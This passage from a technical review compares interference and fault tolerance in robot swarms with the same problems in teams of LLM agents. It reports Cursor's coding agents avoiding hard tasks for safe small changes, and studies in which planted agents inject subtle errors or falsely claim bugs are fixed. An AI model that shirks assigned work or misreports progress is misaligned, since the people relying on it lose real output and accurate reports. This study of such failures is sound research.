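An even simpler model explains why. In a tunnel with a single lane, only the first ant in can reach the end and dig. Any ant that follows blocks its way out and has to turn around before the digger can leave. Sending ants in faster therefore speeds up digging only until they start to meet. The team also found a rule that lets simulated ants sort this out without a leader:

1. An ant that reaches the end of the tunnel becomes more likely to enter again, up to a maximum.
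2. An ant that has to turn back early becomes less likely to enter again, by the same factor.

Under this rule, ants that began with equal workloads soon divided into workers and idlers. Only about half worked, and no ant needed to know how many others there were.

The robot experiments used up to four diggers, which removed magnetic plastic balls from a tunnel three robots wide. The robots were longer than they were wide, so they had trouble turning around. Aguilar and colleagues compared three work rules and ran three trials for each combination of rule and group size.

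| Rule | What a robot does after dropping its load | What happened with four robots |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Goes straight back into the tunnel | Large clogs formed and took a long time to clear |
| Reversal | Goes straight back, but retreats if it can't reach the digging face in time | Clogs still formed but cleared sooner |
| Lorenz | Goes back with a probability that differs between robots, and otherwise rests outside | Fewer clogs formed, especially ones that involved all four robots |

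Under the Active rule, two robots that met near the digging face often took so long to separate that a third and then a fourth drove into them, until they blocked the tunnel. *More Workers Working Might Not Get More Work Done*, Georgia Tech's account of the research, reports that three robots worked well together but a fourth caused a clog that stopped the work. With four robots, both other rules outperformed the Active rule.

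Unequal workloads kept robots out of the tunnel, so fewer of them met, while retreating broke up the clogs that formed anyway. In the ant simulations, combining the two remedies controlled clogs best. But robots that retreated under the Reversal rule dug fastest in pairs, so the rule reduced the harm from adding a third and fourth robot without making them useful.

Idleness helped here because space in the tunnel limited the work, and there were more than enough diggers. Digging was fastest when the tunnel held an average of about 0.75 robots. A resting robot took up no room in the tunnel and could still take over if another failed. In an open field, the same rest would reduce the work done, and in teams that share a reward, idleness can itself be a failure.

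### Foraging robots that learn different habits

Aguilar and colleagues assigned each robot its share of the work. Kaminka and Douchan (2025) found in *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better* that robots can also learn to behave differently from one another. Each robot foraged until it was about to hit another, then chose an evasive move from a short menu, carried it out and went back to foraging. The robots did not communicate, and each learned on its own by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a running estimate of how well each option has worked.

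The learning signal came from a clock. Let *A* be the time that a robot spends on avoidance after a collision threatens, and *P* the time it then works undisturbed until the next one. The effectiveness index is

$$EI = \frac{A}{A+P}$$

and each robot tries to keep it low. A robot that spends 2 seconds on avoidance and then works for 8 has an index of 0.2. The index needs no information from other robots, but it also ignores what a move costs them. Kaminka and Douchan found that robots often lowered their own index at their neighbours' expense, and the swarm as a whole collected less.

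They therefore added an estimate of the delay that a robot's choice causes to others, so that the signal reflected the robot's contribution to the group. Under simplifying assumptions, such as every robot taking part in every collision, they proved that robots that improve on this measure also improve the swarm's total. Real robots can't measure the delay they cause, so each has to estimate it, for instance from its own past avoidance times.

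The first experiments used a warehouse simulator written by engineers at Kiva Systems, the company whose robots Amazon bought for its warehouses. Each of the 20 simulated robots could respond to a collision by moving in the emptiest direction for either 20 or 2,000 milliseconds. Swarms whose robots all made the same choice did worst. Among fixed mixtures, those with 30% to 50% short moves did best. Robots that learned from the effectiveness index did better still, also with a mixture of moves. One plausible reason is that when two robots collide, two short moves leave them in each other's way and two long moves waste time, while one of each clears the path and delays only one robot.

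On real robots, a mix of habits helped only when the robots met often. Kaminka and Douchan ran Krembots, cylinders 6.5 centimetres across, for an hour at a time on a table of 150 by 80 centimetres. The robots could choose between evasive moves of half a second and ten seconds. With four robots, the best swarm was one in which every robot always used the short move. With eight, mixed swarms did best, and in one of the most successful, about half the robots had learned to prefer the short move.

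The evidence for variety is stronger than the evidence for the corrected learning signal. In the simulator, the original index beat every corrected version under ordinary Q-learning, and a corrected version won only under a variant designed for continuous time. But variety isn't always necessary. In an earlier test with 10 to 40 simulated robots, the four best methods included one in which all robots reacted alike and another in which each robot picked a reaction at random. Balch's 1999 study of learning in simulated foraging robots found that uniform groups did better. Kaminka and Douchan attribute the difference in results to the ability of Balch's robots to share the locations of the objects and the home.

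### Language models on a crowded grid

*Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* puts LLM agents in nearly the same situation as foraging robots. In its test, SwarmBench, each agent sees the 5-by-5 block of squares around it, its own coordinates and a record of its last five rounds. An agent can send an anonymous message of up to 120 characters, which only nearby agents receive one round later. All agents choose their moves at the same time. The researchers ran 13 models on five tasks, with five runs of each.

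| Task | What the agents must do | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | Block a faster-moving prey on all four sides | 9.6 captures (o4-mini) |
| Synchronization | Switch all their lights to one state, then all to the other | 12.6 switches (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Foraging | Carry food from a source to a nest | 5.8 deliveries (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Flocking | Arrange themselves into a given shape | 9.4 points of progress toward the shape (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
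| Transport | Push a heavy block out of an exit together, then leave | 0.71 points, more for faster exits (DeepSeek-R1) |

No model was best at every task. Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored above zero on transport, which requires five agents to push in the same direction at once. Scores also varied widely from run to run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average of 12.6 on synchronization had a standard deviation of 9.6.

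The researchers describe several recurring failures. They observed traffic jams, particularly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which agents crowded into a confined area and blocked one another's way to the food or the nest. They use Gemini 2.0 Flash to illustrate information silos, in which a cluster of agents interacted with one another but did not share information with the rest. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed movement bias, a strong preference for one direction that led agents away from the prey. Other agents stayed in one area so long that their five-round memory no longer included the nest's location, and they had to find it again.

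Jams and silos are collective failures because they only happen in a group. Movement bias and forgetting could affect a single agent, but copies of one model may share the same bias, and then no member of the group goes the other way. The paper shows these failures in example runs but doesn't report how often they occur.

Its test of group size is the closest match to the robot results. With Gemini 2.0 Flash in groups of 8, 12 and 16, foraging scores fell as the group grew. Transport improved, because more agents could push, and pursuit was best with 12. The researchers attribute the drop in foraging to congestion around the food and the nest, where robots also crowd, but they did not measure this. The best group size for foraging may be below eight, the smallest they tried.

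Messages between agents changed what individual agents did, but they did not organize the group and did little to keep agents from getting in each other's way. In several tasks, the messages an agent had received predicted its next action better than what it could see did. Yet the content of the messages was only weakly related to the group's score, which depended much more on how the agents moved.

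SwarmBench shows that language models can get in each other's way when they have to share space. All 13 models it tested are now old, and newer ones may handle the grid better. Most LLM agents share a budget or a set of files rather than a space they move through.

### When larger teams of LLM agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. Teams and single agents had comparable computing budgets, so any computation a team used for coordination left less for the task.

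The effect of a team depended on whether the work could be split up. A team with an orchestrator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could examine different parts of a question separately. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depended on the one before. The number of reasoning steps also grew faster than the number of agents, and beyond three or four agents, each had too little of the computing budget left to reason well.

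This resembles robot interference in one respect, because coordination took up a growing share of a fixed budget, as avoidance takes up a growing share of a robot's time. The comparison weakens if each new agent brings its own budget, since the others then lose less when it joins. A fixed budget also makes it hard to tell whether agents are obstructing each other or just have less to work with.

### Many programmers in one codebase

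Two engineering accounts from early 2026 cover larger groups of agents that worked as equals on one program. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin (2026) describes experiments at Cursor, a company that makes programming software. The agents coordinated through a shared file, where each checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and recorded its progress. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time.

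The lock held up Cursor's agents much as a narrow tunnel holds up robots. Agents held it too long or forgot to release it, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three because most of them were waiting. Cursor then removed the lock and let agents read the file freely, but rejected a change if the file had been altered since the agent last read it. This was more reliable, but with nobody in charge, agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and the project went on for long periods without real progress.

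Cursor solved this by giving agents different roles instead of treating them as equals. Planner agents studied the code and created tasks, and worker agents each completed a task without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Agents organized this way worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. That figure measures activity better than quality, but it shows that the agents no longer spent most of their time waiting. More structure did not always help. Cursor dropped an integrator agent, meant to check quality and resolve conflicts, because it created more bottlenecks than it removed.

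*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Nicholas Carlini, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which sixteen copies of Claude worked as equals, with no orchestrator. They wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. Each agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared code. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another.

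This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could pick a different one. But then the agents tried to compile Linux, an operating system whose core is one enormous program. They all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have.

Carlini kept the same team but divided the work differently. A new test compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with Claude's compiler. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the selected files, so agents could look for different bugs in different files at the same time. The finished compiler had about 100,000 lines of code, could build Linux for three types of processor, and cost about $20,000 to produce.

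Both groups of agents had the same problem as Aguilar's robots at the digging face: too many members were at a point where only one could make progress. Cursor's workers, like the resting robots, stayed out of the shared bottleneck, while Carlini's test did the equivalent of widening the tunnel. Because the causes and remedies are similar, these failures are good candidates for counterparts of robot interference. Cursor's timid agents are an exception, since they avoided hard work even after the waiting had stopped. The diagnoses rest on the engineers' own accounts of one project each, without a controlled comparison of the old and new arrangements.

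## A half-broken robot that holds back its swarm

Robots can deadlock or jam even when they all work. A swarm can also fail because one robot breaks and the healthy ones keep responding to it as if it still worked. This usually happens after a partial failure, which disables some of a robot's functions but not others. The best-studied example is a robot whose motors have failed but that still signals to its neighbours.

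Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, identified the problem by working through the possible faults one at a time. Their robots stayed together by radio and turned back when they lost touch with their neighbours. A robot with a dead radio would wander off, and the swarm would carry on without it. But if only its motors failed, the robot would stay in the radio network, and its neighbours would stay near it, which could hold the whole swarm in place. This is a problem only when the swarm has to travel, because a robot that can't move can still help the swarm stay together.

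### Ten robots and a beacon

Bjerknes and Winfield measured the effect with their ten e-pucks, which drift as a group toward a beacon that none of them could locate alone. The type of fault matters because a robot turns away from any object that is too close, whether or not that object is signalling, but uses the other robots' signals to find its way back to the centre of the group. Every robot flashes infrared light 80 times a second and uses a ring of eight sensors to tell where the other robots' flashes come from.

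A robot that loses all power stops flashing, so the others steer around it as they would around a box. A robot that loses only its motors keeps flashing, so its neighbours repeatedly approach it, turn away when they get too close, and return. The swarm gets free only if its drift toward the beacon overcomes this pull. Losing one motor has the same effect as losing both, because the robot can then only turn on the spot.

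Bjerknes and Winfield disabled robots during the journey and timed how long the swarm took to leave them behind. They call this self-repair, although the broken robots are not repaired. The baseline is how long this would take if the fault didn't slow the swarm at all. They ran each case ten times.

| Failed robots | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
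| One, completely dead | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two, completely dead | 453 s | 172 s |
| One, motors only | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two, motors only | 1,279 s | not given |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, compared with more than nine minutes for one half-broken robot. The swarm always escaped from a single half-broken robot, though a healthy robot occasionally stayed behind, circling it. With two half-broken robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, sometimes leaving up to three healthy robots behind. The mean time of 1,279 seconds presumably leaves out the four runs in which the swarm never got away, so it understates the harm.

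In *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016) reproduced the effect in simulation. Their swarm of ten could get past one or two half-broken robots, but three brought it to a halt. They also showed that a low battery could cause this kind of fault. When they let the batteries of four real e-pucks run down, the robots kept signalling for 26 to 30 minutes after their wheels had stopped.

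### The odds that enough robots still work

Engineers often estimate the reliability of a system with spare parts by asking how likely it is that enough of them still work. Bjerknes and Winfield applied this method, known as a k-out-of-N model, to their swarm. It assumes that robots fail independently and that each has the same constant risk of failure. If the mean time before failure is *M*, the chance that a particular robot still works after time *t* is

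$$p = e^{-t/M}$$

The chance that one particular set of *i* robots works while the other *N* − *i* have failed is *p*<sup>i</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>N−i</sup>. Multiplying by the number of possible sets of that size gives the chance that exactly *i* robots work. The swarm functions if at least *k* robots work, so its reliability is the sum over all the acceptable numbers:

$$R = \sum_{i=k}^{N}\binom{N}{i}\,p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{N-i}$$

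Bjerknes and Winfield used a mean time before failure of eight hours (480 minutes), taken from a study by Carlson and colleagues that followed 13 robots for two years. With that figure, the chance that a given robot is still working after 100 minutes is e<sup>−100/480</sup>, or about 0.812.

The result depends heavily on *k*. The drift toward the beacon needs at least five robots. If any five of the ten are enough, the swarm's reliability after 100 minutes is about 0.995. But five is the right number only if failed robots do no harm. Two half-broken robots stopped the swarm in four runs out of ten, so Bjerknes and Winfield assumed that it can tolerate only one, which makes *k* nine. The sum then has just two terms, for ten working robots and for nine:

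$$R = p^{10} + 10\,p^{9}(1-p) \approx 0.125 + 0.288 \approx 0.41$$

The robots are equally likely to break in both calculations, but the spare robots provide far less protection if each broken robot holds back the rest.

### Why a larger swarm is less reliable

Adding robots might seem to help, because a larger swarm can lose more of them. But it also takes longer to get away from a broken robot, and more robots can break in the meantime. Bjerknes and Winfield found that the swarm's speed *v* falls as it grows, while its diameter *d* increases:

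$$v = \frac{C}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad d = D\sqrt{N}$$

*C* and *D* are constants for a given swarm. A robot can break anywhere in the group, so on average the swarm has to travel half its diameter to leave the robot behind. The self-repair time is therefore

$$t_s = \frac{d/2}{v} = \frac{D}{2C}\,N$$

It grows in proportion to the number of robots. The measured 879 seconds for ten robots works out at 87.9 seconds per robot. If the swarm can tolerate failures in up to 10% of its robots during that time, the model gives these values:

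| Robots | Self-repair time | Expected failures in that time | Failures the swarm can tolerate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 88 min | 10.0 | 6 | 0.11 |

At about 35 robots, the expected failures exceed the 10% limit. If each robot's mean time before failure rises from 8 hours to 24, the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 grows from about 20 robots to 70.

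The exact figures are uncertain. The model treats every failure as the worst kind, in which a robot's motors stop but it keeps signalling. It extends the 10% limit to large swarms, although the experiments used only ten robots, and it assumes that the swarm stays circular and equally dense as it grows. The self-repair time comes from ten runs that varied widely.

The general trend has some independent support. In *Pausing Makes Perfect*, Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka simulated robots that travel together by keeping a preferred distance from their neighbours. A swarm of 25 could slowly escape even when a fifth of its robots had stopped, but a single stopped robot disrupted a swarm of 55. Both swarms started in the same small area, so greater crowding in the larger one may explain part of the difference.

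Bjerknes and Winfield expect their approach to apply wherever the task depends on robots interacting, but not where each robot could do the job alone. The foraging simulations in *Anticipating Degradation* fit this distinction. In an open arena, robots with failing motors collected little but hardly affected the others. They did more harm when they blocked narrow corridors. When robots had to work out their positions through a chain of neighbours, a robot with failing sensors could strand all those that depended on it.

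### Finding the robot that has stopped

A swarm can't respond to a broken robot until the other robots notice it. In a 2009 method by Christensen and colleagues, robots flash in step like fireflies, and the others treat a robot that stops flashing as broken. Shefi and colleagues point out that this method misses a robot with dead motors, because its light keeps flashing.

Their own method requires no help from the faulty robot. A moving robot sees only the difference between a neighbour's velocity and its own, and simple robots measure their own velocity poorly. If the robot stands still, any movement it sees must be the neighbour's. The simulated robots therefore copy marching locusts, which stop and start:

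1. Pause, and mark any neighbour that doesn't move as faulty.
2. Move off with the neighbours that did move, and treat the marked ones only as obstacles.
3. Forget the marks and pause again.

In tests with 40 robots, a fifth of them faulty, swarms that used this method settled into a common direction and ordinary swarms did not. But healthy robots look broken while they pause, so their neighbours avoid them. As a result, when no robot was faulty, swarms with fixed pauses lined up less well than ordinary swarms. Ending a pause as soon as 70% of the visible neighbours were moving worked better, though the swarm still sometimes split into groups that headed in different directions.

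### Shutting down, recharging or recalling the robot

Once the others have found a half-broken robot, the simplest response is to shut it down. In Bjerknes and Winfield's experiment, turning it into a dead robot would reduce the delay from about nine minutes to one. But the robot is still in the way. In *Anticipating Degradation*, robots that had to drive around a shut-down robot spent longer near it and were more likely to break down there too. These breakdowns made the obstacle larger, and in corridors it could stop the work entirely.

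Timmis and colleagues tried to isolate and recharge the faulty robots instead. They first had the nearest healthy robot share its energy, but that robot could then run low itself. They also tried using three donors per faulty robot, but the donors got in each other's way. Neither method got the swarm to the beacon when three or more robots had failed.

The team then borrowed an idea from the immune system, which can wall off infected cells. A robot with a low battery broadcasts how much energy it needs, and nearby robots reply with their positions and energy levels. Only as many robots as are needed come to help. They and the faulty robot show a green light, which signals the rest to pass by. With this method, the simulated swarm reached the beacon even when five of its ten robots had failed. But the method works only if the faulty robot can report its own condition and the robots can transfer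 energy, and it would not fix a broken motor.

*Anticipating Degradation* proposes recalling robots before they fail. Its simulated robots wear out gradually, and each compares its own speed, power use and sensing with those of the others. A robot that shows signs of wear drives back to base for repair or replacement. In most conditions, swarms that recalled these robots collected 64% to 209% more objects than swarms that used the same fault detector but shut the robots down. The gain reached 950% when ten robots had to stay in contact in corridors, where the swarms that shut robots down collected almost nothing.

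Much of that advantage arose because the detector raised the alarm earlier than was ideal for shutting robots down. Compared with shutting robots down at the best moment, recalling them usually made a difference of only a few per cent, though results ranged from 16% worse to 50% better. The exception was a group of five robots that had to stay in contact, which did much worse with recalls in both comparisons. Recalled robots can be used again, but recalling them requires a base they can reach and can't help when a robot breaks without warning.

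### Changing how the healthy robots behave

A swarm can also adapt without finding out which robot is at fault. In *QED*, Bossens and Tarapore (2020) used artificial evolution to build a store of up to 4,096 neural-network controllers for a swarm of ten simulated robots. The store held the best controller found for each combination of conditions, such as slower robots or a larger arena. When faults occurred, the swarm switched to whichever stored controller coped best.

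Bossens and Tarapore tested 250 random combinations of faults on five tasks. Faults reduced the median score by 23% to 25%, depending on how they had organized the store of controllers. When the swarm switched to the best controller in the store, the loss was only 8% to 12%, but a working swarm would have to find that controller by trial and error. Building one store took 300 to 900 hours on a 40-core computer.

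This is the only one of these fixes tested on a learned swarm, but it leaves the anchoring problem open. The faults slowed the wheels but never stopped them. The method also did worst at flocking, the task most like travelling to a beacon. Even after switching controllers, the swarms reached only 17% to 24% of the best flocking score that Bossens and Tarapore recorded without faults.

*Fault-Tolerant Multi-Robot Coordination with Limited Sensing within Confined Environments* (Aina, Bagheri and Goldman, 2025) describes real robots that detected an obstruction by touch. Three robots dug pellets from a tunnel while a fourth, switched off, lay across the middle. Each working robot recorded where it bumped into other robots. Bumps counted for less as they aged, so a high count at one place suggested that a robot was stuck there. A robot on its way in then went around the obstruction or turned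 back, while one on its way out pushed the stuck robot toward the exit.

In half an hour, these robots collected nearly twice as many pellets as robots that kept no record. The comparison robots gave up after too many collisions and rested outside, which relieves crowding but does not clear a permanent obstruction. They also accidentally pushed the dead robot deeper into the tunnel. Aina and colleagues ran three trials per method and note that pushing fails in dead ends and that the method gets harder with more robots. The method should also work on a half-broken robot, since it relies on touch rather than signals, but the team did not test one.

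### One faulty agent in a team of language models

LLM agents build on each other's messages, though they don't anchor each other physically. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) planted one faulty agent in each of six existing systems without telling the other agents. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old, and worked on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

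| Team structure | How the agents communicate | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others, who also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchies to a senior agent that sees several versions of an answer. They tested only two systems with each structure, and the systems also differed in their roles and number of agents, so the structure may not explain the whole difference.

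A newer study, *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), ranks the structures differently. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues disrupted the messages between agents, but not the agents themselves, in more than 29,000 runs. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for linear teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Nearly all of the difference arose when the disruption hit the final handover of evidence to the agent that checked it or made the decision. In flat teams, that agent could often get the evidence by another route.

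The two studies introduced different faults, but their explanations agree. A team copes well when the agent making the decision can get the work from a second source, and either structure can provide one. A hierarchy also depends on the agent at the top working correctly. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that in one system with a central agent, an error planted in that agent spread to the entire team every time. Huang and colleagues found that faulty agents did more harm when they assigned the work than when they carried it out.

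Huang and colleagues also tested two remedies. The first was to instruct every agent to challenge the work it received, and the second was to add an inspector that checked and corrected every message. In a three-agent programming team, a faulty programmer cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3, and the two remedies together raised it to 75.0. The inspector's reviews take extra computation.

Checking takes less work if the team knows where to look. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled one agent and tried to identify it from the team's messages. Choosing the agent whose work had changed most was right only 43% of the time, because later agents also do worse when they receive bad work. Subtracting the decline each agent inherited from the others raised this to 77%.

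### Whether a wrong agent is worse than a silent one

Bjerknes and Winfield compared dead and half-broken robots in the same swarm, so for robots it is clear which does more harm. No experiment described in this report makes the same comparison for LLM agents by having one team member stay silent in some runs and give plausible but wrong answers in others.

An agent that writes something wrong may do more harm than one that stops replying, because ordinary software can detect the silence but has more trouble catching the error. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that theories of computer networks often assume clearly defined failures, whereas a language model can fail in the meaning of its output. Huang and colleagues found that code that ran but did the wrong thing hurt teams more than code with obvious errors. In three systems, adding more errors to a message even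 improved the result, because other agents noticed and asked for corrections. A false comment that a bug had been fixed could make agents accept faulty code.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern. Of the failures they could fully trace, 20.7% gave no immediate warning, but the share was 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. At the final handover, flat teams outperformed the others by about 66 percentage points when the message was lost but by only about 42 when it was corrupted, so a second route seems to help more with lost messages than with corrupted ones.

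Wrong answers are also common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs, of which 72 ended in a wrong result and 23 in no answer. The error typically passed through five steps before it became visible. These counts describe how teams fail but don't measure how much harm each kind of faulty agent does.

Yu and colleagues provide some evidence to the contrary. Feeding false information to one agent reduced accuracy by only about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, while feeding it to all of them reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 points. In a separate test, disabling selected agents cut accuracy from 0.32 to 0.17. An agent that stops doing its job can therefore do more damage than one given false information, particularly if no other agent does the same work. But the two tests differed in more than the type of fault, and an agent given false information may reject it.

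Half-broken robots and plausibly wrong agents both do harm because healthy members rely on a signal that doesn't show whether the sender is doing its job. Checks help in both cases: Shefi's robots check whether a neighbour moves, and Huang's inspector checks the work itself. But the robot's signal correctly indicates that a robot is there, and the other robots' rules make them stay, whereas the planted LLM agents supplied false content. Supplying false content also differs from setting a bad example, such as a shortcut that colleagues copy. A closer match to the anchored swarm would be an agent that keeps reporting progress on a task it can no longer do, so that the others keep waiting for it.

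## Evolved swarms that work in simulation and fail on real robots

Deadlocks, traffic jams and partly broken robots can disrupt both hand-written and learned swarms. The reality gap, the drop in performance between simulation and real robots, mostly affects learned swarms, because they train in simulation and can learn to rely on inaccurate details of the simulator. This can happen to a single robot too, but in a swarm each robot's errors also change what its neighbours sense and do, and crowding makes the errors worse.

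### Nine ways to evolve a controller, tested on 20 robots

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, measured the gap between simulation and real robots. To their knowledge, nobody had tested neuro-evolutionary methods on several missions and compared them on real robots. They gave 20 e-puck robots five missions in a walled arena of 4.91 square metres.

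| Mission | What the robots must do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Gather on one of two black areas | Time robots spend in the more popular area, over 180 s |
| Homing | Gather on a black area across the arena | Robots on the area after 120 s |
| Foraging | Travel between food sources and a nest | Round trips in 180 s |
| Shelter | Gather in a space with walls on three sides | Time robots spend inside, over 180 s |
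| Directional gate | Pass through a gate from north to south | Correct crossings minus wrong ones, in 120 s |

The evolved controllers were neural networks that turned sensor readings into speeds for the two wheels. The simplest method, EvoStick, keeps the best 20 of 100 networks in each generation and replaces the other 80 with mutated copies of them. Two more advanced methods, CMA-ES and xNES, use a statistical description of where good networks lie to guide the search. A fourth, NEAT, evolves the wiring of the network as well as the strength of its connections. Using different settings and starting networks with these methods produced nine variants.

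Hasselmann and colleagues added two baselines, Chocolate and a random walk. Chocolate, an earlier method from the same laboratory, assembles a controller from six prewritten behaviours, such as moving toward a light or away from neighbours, and six conditions for switching between them, such as a black floor. In the random walk, a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on. The random walk isn't optimized, so a design method that can't beat it has failed.

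Each design run could use 200,000 simulated trials. The team ran every design method ten times on each mission and loaded the resulting controllers onto the robots without changes. They computed the scores by tracking the robots with an overhead camera, and discarded no runs.

In simulation, the evolved networks clearly beat the random walk and did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the real robots, all nine variants did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. The few differences between the variants in simulation also disappeared, so choosing the one with the best simulated score would not have helped. Chocolate's controllers did the missions satisfactorily with the same robots and the same number of simulated trials, so the missions were feasible.

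### Stuck robots and squashed circles

Hasselmann and colleagues noticed that the real robots formed clusters, mostly against the walls. Simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while real ones tended to get stuck, probably because the simulator did not model friction accurately enough.

Second, the simulated robots moved in orderly circles, but some of the real ones followed squashed, irregular paths. The team attributes this to the simulator treating all the robots as identical, when real e-pucks differ slightly in their sensors and motors. As a result, the swarm's orderly motion broke down, most noticeably in foraging and at the gate.

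Crowding made both problems worse. Three of the five missions require robots to gather, so the better a swarm does at them, the more time its robots spend close together, where the simulator is least accurate.

Mauro Birattari, who led the research, gave an example in a press release from the Université libre de Bruxelles. Suppose robots have to travel back and forth between two areas. Evolution may produce a controller that drives each robot in a circle touching both areas. This works very well in simulation, but if one wheel is slightly too large, the circle changes size and misses the areas.

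The geometry of two-wheeled robots shows how sensitive such a path is. If the wheels are a distance *L* apart and roll at speeds *v*<sub>1</sub> (outer) and *v*<sub>2</sub> (inner), the robot follows a circle of radius

$$R = \frac{L}{2}\cdot\frac{v_1+v_2}{v_1-v_2}$$

To drive in a circle with a radius of 50 centimetres, a robot with wheels 5 centimetres apart must roll its outer wheel about 10.5% faster than its inner one. If the outer wheel is 1% too large, the radius shrinks to about 45.5 centimetres, and if it is 1% too small, the radius grows to about 55.6. The percentage error in the radius is roughly ten times the error in the wheel size, because the radius depends on the small difference between two similar speeds. A robot that steered by a light could correct its course, but in a simulator with perfect wheels, driving in a fixed circle works just as well.

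### The case for overfitting

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data and then does badly on new data. Hasselmann and colleagues think their evolved networks overfitted the simulator. An overfitted controller still attempts the intended task, unlike one that scores well by doing something else.

They argue that the simulator must have been reasonably accurate, because the random walk scored about the same in simulation and reality. Chocolate used the same simulator and its score dropped much less than the evolved networks' scores did, so the size of the drop depends on the design method as well as on the simulator.

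The random walk is a limited check, though, because it doesn't bring robots together. It therefore does little to test how well the simulator handles friction in a crowd, which the team found it did poorly. The result is still consistent with overfitting, since a simulator can be accurate for most behaviour and have a few errors, and a powerful search is likely to find controllers that depend on those errors.

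Controllers can perform worse outside the simulator they were designed in even when the new environment is no more complex, so the drop on real robots need not come from reality being more complex than any simulator, as is commonly suggested. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari designed controllers in one simulator and evaluated them in a second, which they called a pseudo-reality. Performance dropped, although the second simulator was no more complex than the first. They had chosen it by trial and error to reproduce the drop seen on real robots, so they repeated the test with many simulators sampled at random around the original, and performance dropped there too.

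In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari (2022) asked whether the hand-picked pseudo-reality was just a better simulator. If so, controllers designed in it should do better on real robots. They designed 80 controllers for aggregation and foraging, half in each simulator, and ran them on 20 e-puck robots. The performance drop is the share of the simulated score that the swarm lost in reality.

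| Design method | Simulator used for design | Average drop | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Original | 29% | 20–38% |
| Chocolate | Pseudo-reality | 25% | 13–37% |
| EvoStick | Original | 81% | 74–88% |
| EvoStick | Pseudo-reality | 86% | 80–92% |

Changing the simulator made no clear difference, while changing the design method made a very large one. EvoStick's controllers seem to overfit whichever simulator they evolve in.

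Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016) varied how long the design process ran. They found that, beyond a certain point, further optimization kept improving a swarm's score in simulation but made it perform worse in reality, which they called overdesign. The simulator's errors alone do not easily explain this, because they stay the same however long the optimization runs.

### Noise, better simulators and fewer choices

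Researchers usually add random noise to the simulated sensors and motors and vary the starting conditions, so that a controller can't rely on exact values. Hasselmann and colleagues did both for every method, and the evolved networks still failed. One possible reason is that momentary noise tends to average out over a run, whereas a robot with an oversized wheel always errs in the same direction.

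A more accurate simulator would also help, but Kuckling doubts that accuracy alone can solve the problem. No simulation is identical to the real system, and simulating hundreds or thousands of robots in fine detail would take an impractical amount of computing power. Hasselmann and colleagues add that correcting the simulator after watching particular controllers fail may help only with those controllers and missions, and that it requires the human intervention automatic design is supposed to avoid.

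Chocolate addresses this problem by giving the search fewer choices. The search can combine and adjust Chocolate's modules but can't produce a finely balanced movement that works only in one simulator. The drawbacks are that the robots have a narrower range of behaviour, they may score lower in simulation, and people have to write the modules.

The comparison can't show how much of Chocolate's advantage comes from having fewer choices and how much from the human knowledge built into its modules. Chocolate's developers also designed it specifically to cope with the reality gap, whereas the nine evolutionary variants had no such restriction. A thesis by Hasselmann explores two methods that fall between these approaches, Arlequin and Nata, which use neural networks as the modules and so need less human expertise.

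Modules may also help when the robots change. Kegeleirs, Garzon Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms*, moved controllers between two kinds of ground robot with equivalent abilities. The controllers could sometimes transfer, but rerunning the design method for the new robot could give better results. When there is time to rerun it, a transferable design method is therefore more useful than a transferable controller.

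Stopping evolution early directly addresses overdesign, but it is hard to know when to stop because the simulated score keeps rising after real performance has begun to fall. In a method described by Hasselmann and colleagues, Koos and colleagues test some controllers on real robots during design and use the results to predict which others will transfer. This undermines the main reason for using a simulator, which is to avoid repeated tests on hardware.

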